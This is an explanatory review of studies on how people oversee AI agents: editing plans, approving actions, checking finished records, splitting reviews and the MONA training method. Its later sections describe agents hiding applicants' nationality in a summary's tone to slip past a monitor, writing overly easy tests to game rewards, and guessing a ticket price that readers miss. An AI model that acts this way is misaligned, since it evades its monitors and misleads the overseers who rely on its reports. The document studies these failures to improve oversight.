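The first main step of the currency plan logged in to the user's account, and the second covered both trades, buying 10,000 euros and selling 5,000 dollars. Because the agent turned each main step into one action, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. To fix the plan, a participant had to split the second step in two, using a button on the editing screen.

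| Runs that ended correctly | Hands-off | Approves actions | Edits the plan | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

People who could edit the currency plan completed both trades in 10% or 13% of runs, while nobody else completed both. The gain is reliable, but about seven in eight of those who could edit the plan still failed the task.

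Editing did harm on the alarm task. The user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday, except on Thursday, when it should go off at eight in the evening. The agent's plan was correct. When people could edit it, the average grade fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other, and successful runs fell from 95% to 75% where the agent then worked alone. Grades also fell for the flight and trip plans, and for the television repair plan, which was already flawed. The researchers excluded four people who each produced more than three poor plans, so editing probably did slightly more harm among all participants.

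Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times, although only the television repair plan needed a deletion. Some may have deleted a step to rewrite it. Others may have meant to simplify, since some participants complained that the plans were too detailed, but trimming a step can remove a date or an account number that the agent needs.

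Whether letting people edit plans helps therefore depends on how many of the plans are faulty. Success in the group that only edited plans was 10 points higher than in the hands-off group on the currency task, but 20 points lower on the alarm task. If every plan were like one of these two, editing would raise overall success only if more than two-thirds were like the currency plan. An agent that mostly writes sound plans would do worse with editors of this kind.

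### What approving single actions added

People who approved actions saw each one before it ran. They could let it proceed, type feedback, or choose a different action from a list and fill in its details. Of the 124 people in the two groups that approved actions, 114 stepped in at least once.

On the currency task, approving actions alone did not help, because it lets people stop a bad action but does not alert them to a missing one. The agent proposed logging in and then buying the euros, and participants had no reason to refuse either. It never proposed selling the dollars, and participants could not add a step once the run had started.

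In the itinerary task, by contrast, the plan correctly told the agent to show the traveller the possible routes and ask which one to take. Instead, the agent usually picked the first route, which conflicted with the request, and booked hotels to match. Nobody could have found this mistake by reading the plan, but people who approved actions had a chance to see the wrong route and change it. Approving actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23% among people who could not edit the plan, and from 3% to 22% among those who could. This was the only task where approving actions made a reliable difference to the result, and even with approval, more than three quarters of the runs failed.

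Approval did not help with the television repair, where the plan ended with a step to notify the user that the agent had no action for. In the example run that He and colleagues print, the agent booked the repair a second time instead. The group that approved actions succeeded in 42% of runs, against 44% for the hands-off group, even though a duplicate booking sounds easy to refuse.

The agent got the result wrong in 235 of the 717 cases in which the plan was sound, and the itinerary task accounted for at least close to half of those failures. The agent mostly either filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports, from a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, that experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. With the agent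 in this experiment, that assumption would have been wrong for about a third of the sound plans. Newer agents follow their plans much better, but a plan still cannot show how an agent will fill in the details the plan leaves open.

Approving actions did not make people better at judging the finished result. After each run, participants said whether they trusted the outcome, and they were right about 65% of the time whether or not they had approved the actions. Trusting every outcome would have been right in 54% of the hands-off group's runs, so seeing the result helped people somewhat. On the itinerary task, 38% of those who approved actions without editing judged the outcome correctly, compared with 37% of the hands-off group, even though the approvers had watched the agent choose the route.

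### Effort, confidence and experience

People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration on a standard workload questionnaire. Approving actions affected how much effort people reported and how well they thought they had done. People were less confident about whichever stage they had worked on, and the hands-off group was the most confident. Lower confidence might be appropriate in an experiment where nearly half the runs failed, but it did not come with better calibrated trust.

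Participants who rated themselves as more experienced with automatic assistants, such as Siri, trusted the agent more and saw less risk in it. They were also slightly worse at judging whether a result was right, with a correlation of −0.20 between experience and calibrated trust in the outcome. The correlation for experience with language models was −0.12, which could be due to chance. Neither kind of experience was clearly related to calibrated trust in the plan or to how well the task went. These relations are weak and rely on people's own ratings of their experience. They give little reason to think that familiarity harms judgement, though they do count against the idea that familiarity alone improves it.

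The experiment compared groups doing the same tasks, so it is reasonable evidence that letting people edit short plans or approve actions does not reliably improve either their judgement or the outcome. The success rates come from an old model and are weak evidence about current agents. The plans had only two to four main steps and participants had no money at stake, so the experiment does not show how carefully people would read a forty-step plan for moving their own savings. Participants also could not revise the plan once the run began, whereas people using real agents often can.

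The experiment also does not settle whether people judge a whole plan differently from its individual actions. The people who approved actions had first judged the whole plan, but the published results do not compare that judgement with their decisions on each action.

### Approval rates in real use

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of these prompts in March 2026, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Gomes and McPeak, of the coding tool Cursor, likewise write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop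 reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If 3 commands in 100 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, and so does one who rejects 3 at random without reading any. The approval rate measures how strict reviewers are, but not how well they distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones. It could also rise because the agent proposed fewer dangerous commands.

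Users treat whole plans quite differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives a reason to expect this. Prompts for dozens of single actions become a nuisance, and users sometimes stop paying attention to them. Claude Code's Plan Mode instead shows the intended steps at the start, so the user can edit or approve them together. In the company's experience, users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy.

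People may review plans more carefully than actions, but rejections alone don't show this. Someone may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have just remembered something they forgot to ask for. Claude Code's users also know what they want from their own projects, while the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* judged plans for errands that someone else had made up. That may explain why so few participants distrusted a plan. Neither figure for Claude Code measures how many faulty plans users approve.

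Some evidence suggests that people also follow the agent's judgement on questions of strategy. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The experimenters randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If each choice had two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time. Questions like these often have more than one reasonable answer, so 86% is not a rate of mistakes. But the result suggests that an expert can approve every important decision in an analysis and still end up with mostly the agent's choices.

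### One dangerous command among many

Measuring the share of faults that reviewers catch requires a test with known faults. To run one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work with Claude Code in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured.

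The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most of them were recognisable. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at about the 3% rate at which ordinary users reject prompts, they were only about 11 percentage points more likely to reject a dangerous command than a harmless one. This is a rough guess because the published results don't include the testers' own false rejection rate.

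The catch rate also fell during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Hogarth and Einhorn's account predicts something similar for long series. The drop may reflect fatigue, or the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who saw the dangerous command early. For example, someone who approves everything immediately gets through more prompts.

Testers working on a stranger's project have less to lose than developers working on their own, and they may have assumed that the study's environment was safe. Both would make real users more careful than the testers. Anthropic also had an interest in a low catch rate for people, because it published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with the automated check. Even so, real users would have to be several times as attentive as these testers to catch even half of such commands.

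### What people do as they gain experience

Many users stop approving single actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until the agent stops.

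Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions may simply replace some of the lost refusals, because users who have switched approvals off can object only by interrupting. Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of vigilance. The most common reason for them, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. The trend may partly reflect who stays, since people who reach 750 sessions are those whom the agent suited.

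Fewer approvals do not necessarily make the work worse. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent was improving over those months, which could explain both changes.

People approve single actions least often on the most complicated work. In a sample of actions Claude took through other companies' software, 87% of those on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is harder when there are hundreds. The agent stops to ask questions more than twice as often on complex tasks as on the simplest ones, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. These figures depend on an AI model's classification of the records and cover only one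 company's models.

As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. These rules can be broader than they sound. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost any action on the computer, including deleting files. Including users who had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, 62% had at some point turned off these prompts or bypassed approvals altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals bypassed.

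In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in late October it began extending this default to most of its apps. Claude Code now goes back to asking the user only after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. People might read each prompt more carefully when there are fewer of them, but these figures don't measure that. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

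## Checking the record of a finished AI task

Someone who lets an AI agent work without approving its actions can still check its record afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three linked studies of how well people do this. Each had twelve participants, all employees of one large technology firm with some experience of AI agents. They used or reviewed the work of the web agent Magentic-UI, which keeps its record in text and screenshots. The researchers first watched people use the ordinary record, then tried three ways of summarising it, and finally compared a new display with the ordinary one.

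### Pizza, tuna recipes and aquarium passes

In the study of the ordinary record, each participant ran three tasks at once, so that they would look away from a task and come back to it.

| Task | Finished attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online basket | 9 | 1 |
| Save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out how much annual aquarium passes would save a family | 12 | 10 |

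Participants could edit the plan, step in or try again, so these figures measure the person and the agent together. The agent never worked alone in this study, so we can't tell how many mistakes the participants prevented.

The single pizza failure came from a participant who also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read and believed the record, which listed three items as added, but the basket held only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the site's appetiser section, although its heading was visible.

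The aquarium task asked how much two adults with children aged five and two would save over four visits by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. For six participants, the agent could not find the youth ticket price, so it estimated one. Only three of the six noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. A guess that was $5 too high would add $20 to the calculated saving over four visits, but the final figure would look as precise as one based on the real price.

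The agent made other choices that most participants overlooked. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed each wanted a different calculation. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less. Two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The agent seems to have made whichever assumption took the least work. It consistently assumed a non-resident at the aquarium, where getting resident prices meant ticking a box, and a resident at the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page. The researchers counted such defaults as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, so they would have found more errors with a stricter standard.

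Many participants looked mainly at the final result, or opened the record only if the result seemed unlikely. An estimated ticket price produces a total that looks ordinary, so it gives them no reason to open the record. Participants who did open it found the text and screenshots long and repetitive. Others had doubts but dropped them. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted the answer anyway.

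*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews from Dhanorkar and colleagues' *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), in which 17 software developers described similar habits of spot-checking and making quick judgements instead of doing a full review. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made checking afterwards easier, so people with longer records to read may check an even smaller share.

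### A flowchart, a cited summary and a checklist

The researchers next tested whether a shorter record would help. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the previous study, imagined that they had set a task and come back to find it finished. They decided whether the agent's answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to judge from the information given. The researchers had written three kinds of summary by hand:

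- a flowchart, which showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows;
- a cited summary, which explained the answer in a short text with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots;
- a specification, which listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family did not want guest passes.

The full record was always available beside the summary. With each kind of summary, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one.

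| | Flowchart | Cited summary | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct judgements of right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time on wrong answers | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |
| Average time on right answers | 320 s | 574 s | 492 s |

The requirements list did best on both right and wrong answers, but these percentages correspond to only 23 judgements of wrong answers and 12 of right answers for each display. On wrong answers, the list led the flowchart by six judgements. Each display also had its own tasks, so easier questions could explain part of the list's lead.

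When scoring, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement for one of the two wrong answers shown with the flowchart, one of the two shown with the list, and both of those shown with the cited summary. This may have raised scores for the cited summary, but it is unlikely to explain why the list beat the flowchart.

Checking was slow with all three displays. Participants estimated that doing a task themselves would take seven to eight minutes on average. Checking the agent's answer took about six and a half minutes with the flowchart or the cited summary, and almost nine with the list. The checking times include thinking aloud and filling in answers, so everyday checking would be quicker. Still, people gain little by handing over a task if checking the result takes nearly as long as doing it.

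### Sensible steps taken as proof

Half of the twelve participants said at least once that they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, which was the clearest pattern in their explanations. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct", and another could imagine following a similar process. Plausible plans mislead people in much the same way before a run starts.

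Sensible steps are only weak evidence of a right answer, because an agent that goes wrong usually takes sensible steps too. Suppose an agent follows a sensible process in 95% of the runs that end in a right answer and in 80% of those that end in a wrong one. A reviewer who starts at even odds and sees a sensible process should raise the chance that the answer is right to only about 54%. The mistake is usually inside a step. For example, a flowchart box labelled "find ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it.

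Participants still got lost when the process was missing. One described the context in the requirements list as "very torn apart". Another struggled with the cited summary because it could present the steps in reverse order, which made it hard to tell whether an early error had affected the later steps. Participants went back to the full record eight times when they had the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited summary. These visits may explain some of the extra time participants took with the list, and perhaps some of their accuracy with it. The researchers wonder whether not seeing the process might help by making people think harder.

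The list also showed what the agent had failed to find. One participant ranked it first for this reason and felt that the other two displays made the result look more certain than it was. On average, participants liked the full record least of the four options, but the eight who were also asked which option would best help them check an answer ranked it highest. It seems they knew the record contained the details they needed but didn't want to read it.

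All these tasks were questions with a definite answer, which probably favoured the display built around the answer. The shop's move is a different kind of task. A list of its requirements might say that the website runs on the new records, the copy has passed its check, the old records are gone and the owner knows. If the agent deleted the old records before checking the copy, and the copy happened to be good, every requirement would still be ticked. A flowchart would show this dangerous order, but the list would show it only if somebody had included a requirement about the process, such as keeping a complete set of records at all times.

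### A linked checklist against the ordinary record

For the final study, the researchers put the requirements and assumptions next to the full record and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

Twelve new participants judged eight answers produced with GPT-5, an OpenAI model since overtaken by stronger ones. In one task, the agent had calculated that annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art would save a group $195, when the right answer was $265. The tasks were split into two sets, each with two right and two wrong answers. Every participant did one set with the ordinary record and the other with the new display. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of sets with displays across participants, so differences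 between tasks matter less here than in the comparison of summaries. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

The researchers report their results as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| | Ordinary record | New display | Effect size |
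|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

People who found an error found it about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but the plausible range for this effect is −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no gain at all. The range is about zero to 1.9 for confidence and −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy. Twelve participants are too few to rule out either a useful improvement or a loss in accuracy.

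Based on the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with the ordinary record and the same number with the new display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the 24 right answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the ordinary record and none with the new display.

The change in confidence was more worrying. With the ordinary record, people who approved an answer gave an average confidence of 5.0 when it was right and 3.6 when it was wrong, so low confidence was a useful warning. With the new display, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so low confidence no longer helped identify errors. This comparison rests on only eleven missed errors per display, but the change would matter to anyone who rechecks only the approvals they feel unsure about.

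The ticks may have caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick. A reader could feel that they had checked the answer twice when both checks relied on the same mistaken account. One participant accepted a result because the steps, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Checking the arithmetic in the aquarium task would not reveal that the agent had guessed one of the prices.

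Many participants redid the task in the browser, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Several said they would not do this in everyday life. A working version of the display would also need an AI model to write the lists, and that model could add mistakes.

### Live web pages in place of a log

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through the records of 96 web tasks and found that agents took about twelve steps on average, but a reader needed only about three of them to check the answer. The rest included loading home pages, scrolling and running searches that the agent later abandoned. Their tool uses a language model to pick out the pages that matter, then reopens them as live pages with the agent's filters and searches in place and the evidence highlighted.

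Fourteen people recruited through a university checked eight answers, four of them wrong. They used the tool for half the tasks and an ordinary interface for the other half, which showed the answer, links to sources and a list of steps. They had to submit the correct answer, so spotting an error was not enough.

| | Ordinary interface | Live evidence pages |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people got the answer right | 168 s | 130 s |
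| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Correct when the agent was right | 89% | 96% |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 61% | 68% |

The gains in speed and confidence were reliable, but the gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. When the AI's answer was wrong, 19 of 28 submissions were correct instead of 17. The linked checklist had similar results, although the tools and participants were different. Together, the two small studies are stronger evidence than either alone that people checked faster and more confidently but hardly more accurately.

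Recordings of the sessions suggest that people using the ordinary interface lost time switching between the agent's answer and their own browser, and that some lost time redoing the task from the beginning. With the live pages, people completed half of their successful checks without leaving the tool. However, some checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were right.

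The tool also missed about one in seven of the pages that mattered, and a reader who looks only at the tool is unlikely to notice a missing page. Sometimes, though, a gap is informative. When one agent was asked which accessible bar was closest to a museum in Philadelphia, it answered from general knowledge without relying on any web page, and an empty list of evidence would make that obvious.

### Where a clearer display did help

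Two other experiments found that graphical displays improved accuracy considerably. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people who had used coding agents answered multiple-choice questions about ten recorded runs. They answered 95% correctly with a visual trace that marked failed actions in red, and 76% with the plain log. They took 44 seconds with the trace and 100 with the log. But the questions asked what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. Someone asked to locate an error already knows that there is one, unlike a user who comes back to a message that the job is done. Red marks would not have helped with the aquarium task, because estimating a price is not a failed action.

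Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 students check AI solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one format, and nine of the ten contained a planted error. Students who saw an interactive graph of the steps judged 86% of the solutions correctly, compared with 74% for students who saw plain text. They also named the faulty step correctly more often (85% against 66%).

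The mathematics graph and the flowchart held different information, which may be why the graph did better. The graph showed every number and operation, so a student could redo each calculation from the graph itself. The flowchart only named the agent's actions, and the reader had to look in the screenshots to find out whether the agent had carried them out properly. The students' scores were also high partly because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. Someone who rejected all ten would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved, but could not have named the faulty steps. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about false rejections.

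People find it harder to judge an AI model's answer correctly from its reasoning when they cannot redo the work themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were meant to be too hard for the participants. Each of the 125 participants, split into five groups of 25, judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and received a bonus of 25 cents per correct judgement.

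| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, the full reasoning improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by the same amount as the arguments for and against. These figures don't quite support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against really helped. The full reasoning made people more willing to accept right answers, but they still accepted just over half of the wrong ones. The two-sided arguments made people slightly more willing to reject answers, so they are the better choice for a reviewer when a wrong approval would do more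 harm than a wrong refusal. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the differences between the kinds of explanation could partly be chance.

### Checks that could not expose the fault

A reviewer can also test the finished work directly instead of reading about it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases.

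Few of the failures came from not checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, the person made some check beyond the supplied tests. In 40 cases the check addressed the requirements of the task, and in 35 it produced evidence that could reveal the defect. People recognised the defect in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects, one through a general check and one by reading the code.

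One task shows why so many checks were useless. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In the shop, a faulty copy could still show hundreds of customers and reassure the owner who opened the new system. Comparing the number of records with a count made before the move would be a better test.

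People rarely realized that they had left the defect in place. In 34 of the 43 cases where this happened, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed the defect, averaging about 11 minutes on the tasks where they did and about 6 on the others.

Omissions may be the hardest faults to find from a record. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people looking for errors in AI reasoning detected omitted steps least often. The researchers suggest that readers may assume a missing step was too obvious to mention. An agent's record mostly describes what the agent did, so it is hard to discover from the record that the agent never opened a section of the recipe. A participant in the linked-checklist study similarly complained that they could check certain facts but not whether the search had been complete.

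Dissanayake and colleagues' participants got better at checking after they saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had actually performed. Their success with hidden defects rose from 28% to 51% in the next three tasks. They did not check more often, but more of their checks could expose the defect. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the improvement.

An obvious failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came between the failed task and the one with the hidden defect. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so it is too early to conclude that a single success makes reviewers relax.

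## Splitting the review into parts and using AI reviewers

Checking an agent's record can take almost as long as doing the task, and reviewers still approve many wrong results. Giving each reviewer less to check or handing some of the checking to an AI system might help. Researchers have tried both, mostly with computer programs, restaurant recommendations, simulated household tasks and questions with two possible answers. Their results apply to agents' plans mainly by analogy.

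### Smaller pieces and the gaps between them

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the general method of dividing a task into subtasks, and dividing those again, until a person can reliably oversee each one. In the shop, a database specialist could check the copy command and a web developer could check the switch, and neither would need to understand the other's step.

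Splitting a plan among reviewers can hide mistakes in the order of its steps. If five people each review one step of the shop's plan, all five approve, because none of them can see that the deletion comes before the check. Reviewers could look at pairs of steps instead, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 in a five-step plan to 190 in a twenty-step plan and 780 in a forty-step plan.

Whether splitting a review is worthwhile depends on where the faults are. Suppose a reviewer of whole plans catches half of all faults, while reviewers of single steps catch 90% of the faults inside a step and none of those between steps. Splitting then catches more faults only if more than about 56% of them lie inside a step. Splitting can also block more sound plans. If five reviewers each check one step, each wrongly reject 5% of sound steps independently of the others, and one rejection stops the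 plan, they stop about 23% of sound plans.

Reviewers could also divide the work by requirement instead of by step. One person would ask whether a complete set of records exists at every moment, and another whether the agent stays within its authority. The first person has to read the copy, the deletion and the check together, and so has a good chance of seeing the fault. But this works only if somebody has thought of the requirement. Shi and colleagues warn that some tasks don't divide cleanly and that subtasks can be under-specified or lose their context.

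### Dividing programs into named parts

Splitting the task into parts has helped people repair computer programs. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 30 programmers tried to fix code that GPT-4, then a leading model, had written for competition problems. Eleven were experts, including six olympiad medallists. The other 19 could solve problems of medium difficulty but rarely hard ones. The researchers left out problems that GPT-4 had solved, so all 30 programs were faulty.

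A programmer received either the original program or a version that a language model had divided into named functions, one for each subtask. The researchers used a divided version only if it produced the same test outputs as the original, so the division rearranged the code without fixing it.

| Programs that people fully repaired | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 56.7% | 30.0% |
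| Divided program | 90.0% | 63.3% |

Non-experts with the divided programs did slightly better than experts with the originals. They were also faster, needing 12 minutes instead of 40 for their programs to pass 68% of the tests on average. Nearly all the benefit came on hard problems.

Wen and colleagues chose between possible divisions by a score they call assistive value:

assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt,

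where q(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after a person has worked on it for time t, and T is the time limit. A division scores higher if people repair the program sooner or more completely. The researchers gave a language model five pairs of better and worse divisions, with programmers' comments on them, and the model used these examples to criticise, revise and rank new divisions.

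When people compared two divisions without repairing anything, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing the examples. Designers of review forms for AI plans should therefore measure how well reviewers do with each version instead of asking which one they like.

Some ways of dividing a program even exposed faults in how its parts fit together. In a problem about doors, the divided program had one function for all the doors and another for a single door, which made it obvious that the program treated each door separately even though the doors affected one another. In another program, two special cases had their own functions, and people quickly noticed that a third was missing. The programmers could see these faults because each of them still had the whole program, unlike five people who each receive one step of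 the shop's plan.

Because every program was faulty, the study did not measure how often people would reject sound work. Wen and colleagues also did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook, such as a deletion in the wrong place.

Later work has had mixed results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI model answered the subtasks it was confident about and passed the others to people. On factual questions that required several lookups, people alone got 45% right and the AI alone 30%, and the combination beat both. On questions about long stories, people got 37.5% right alone and 62.5% with the subtasks, the same as the AI. The AI had answered almost all of those subtasks, so the researchers attribute the improvement to the subtasks directing people to the relevant passages, though people would also have scored 62.5% by copying the AI's answers.

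### Training an agent on approval of each step

Splitting the review also matters when developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a high reward. If the reward doesn't fully match what the developers want, the system can learn to score well by doing something they would not want, which researchers call reward hacking. A multi-step reward hack only works if at least two steps are combined, so a reviewer may see nothing wrong with any single step.

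Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes the incentive for such hacks even when nobody can detect them. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action gets credit for its own reward and for later ones:

credit for action t = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. MONA cuts off everything after the first term and adds an approval score aₜ:

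credit for action t = rₜ + aₜ.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without waiting for the result. An agent therefore gains nothing from a step that sets up a later trick, unless the overseer thinks the step is a good idea. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment with simulated loan applications, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A second copy of the model, the monitor, penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The first copy could therefore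 score well above 70% only by conveying nationality in the rewrite without the monitor noticing.

Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did this. They scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, performance fell sharply, which shows that the decisions depended on it. The agents hid the information in the tone of the rewrite. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the rewrite praised a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English teacher with identical finances, it warned that the margin was extremely low.

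Agents trained with MONA scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect their decisions. Both methods used the same rewards, and the only difference was that under MONA, the reward for the final decision did not influence how the agent learned to write the summary. The experiment had only two steps and the model is now old, but it shows a real system learning the kind of fault that step-by-step review misses, because a reviewer could reasonably approve an upbeat summary and then a decision that followed from it.

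### What MONA costs and what the overseer has to foresee

An agent trained with MONA usually earns less measured reward than one trained the ordinary way. In the loan experiment, the MONA agents lost only the reward they could have gained by breaking the rule. In another experiment, the agent wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and code that did little more than pass them. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but better on a separate, thorough set.

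MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer's approval would probably not have led the program to it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking. They intend it for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow.

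MONA depends on what the overseer can foresee. If the overseer of the shop's agent thinks that deleting the old records straight away is tidy, MONA will train the agent to do so. Ordinary training on results would at least penalise the 5% of moves that lose the records. MONA therefore protects people from plans they can't follow, but not from their own mistakes about plans they think they understand. It also can't prevent a single bad action that earns approval on its own, such as telling users what they want to hear.

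The method works only if approval is a forecast. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make a loan decision from each summary, and they scored the summary on the result. The agents soon learned again to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the copy responded to that signal. MONA's overseer has to judge a decision by what was known when it was made, as Baron and Hershey recommended that people do.

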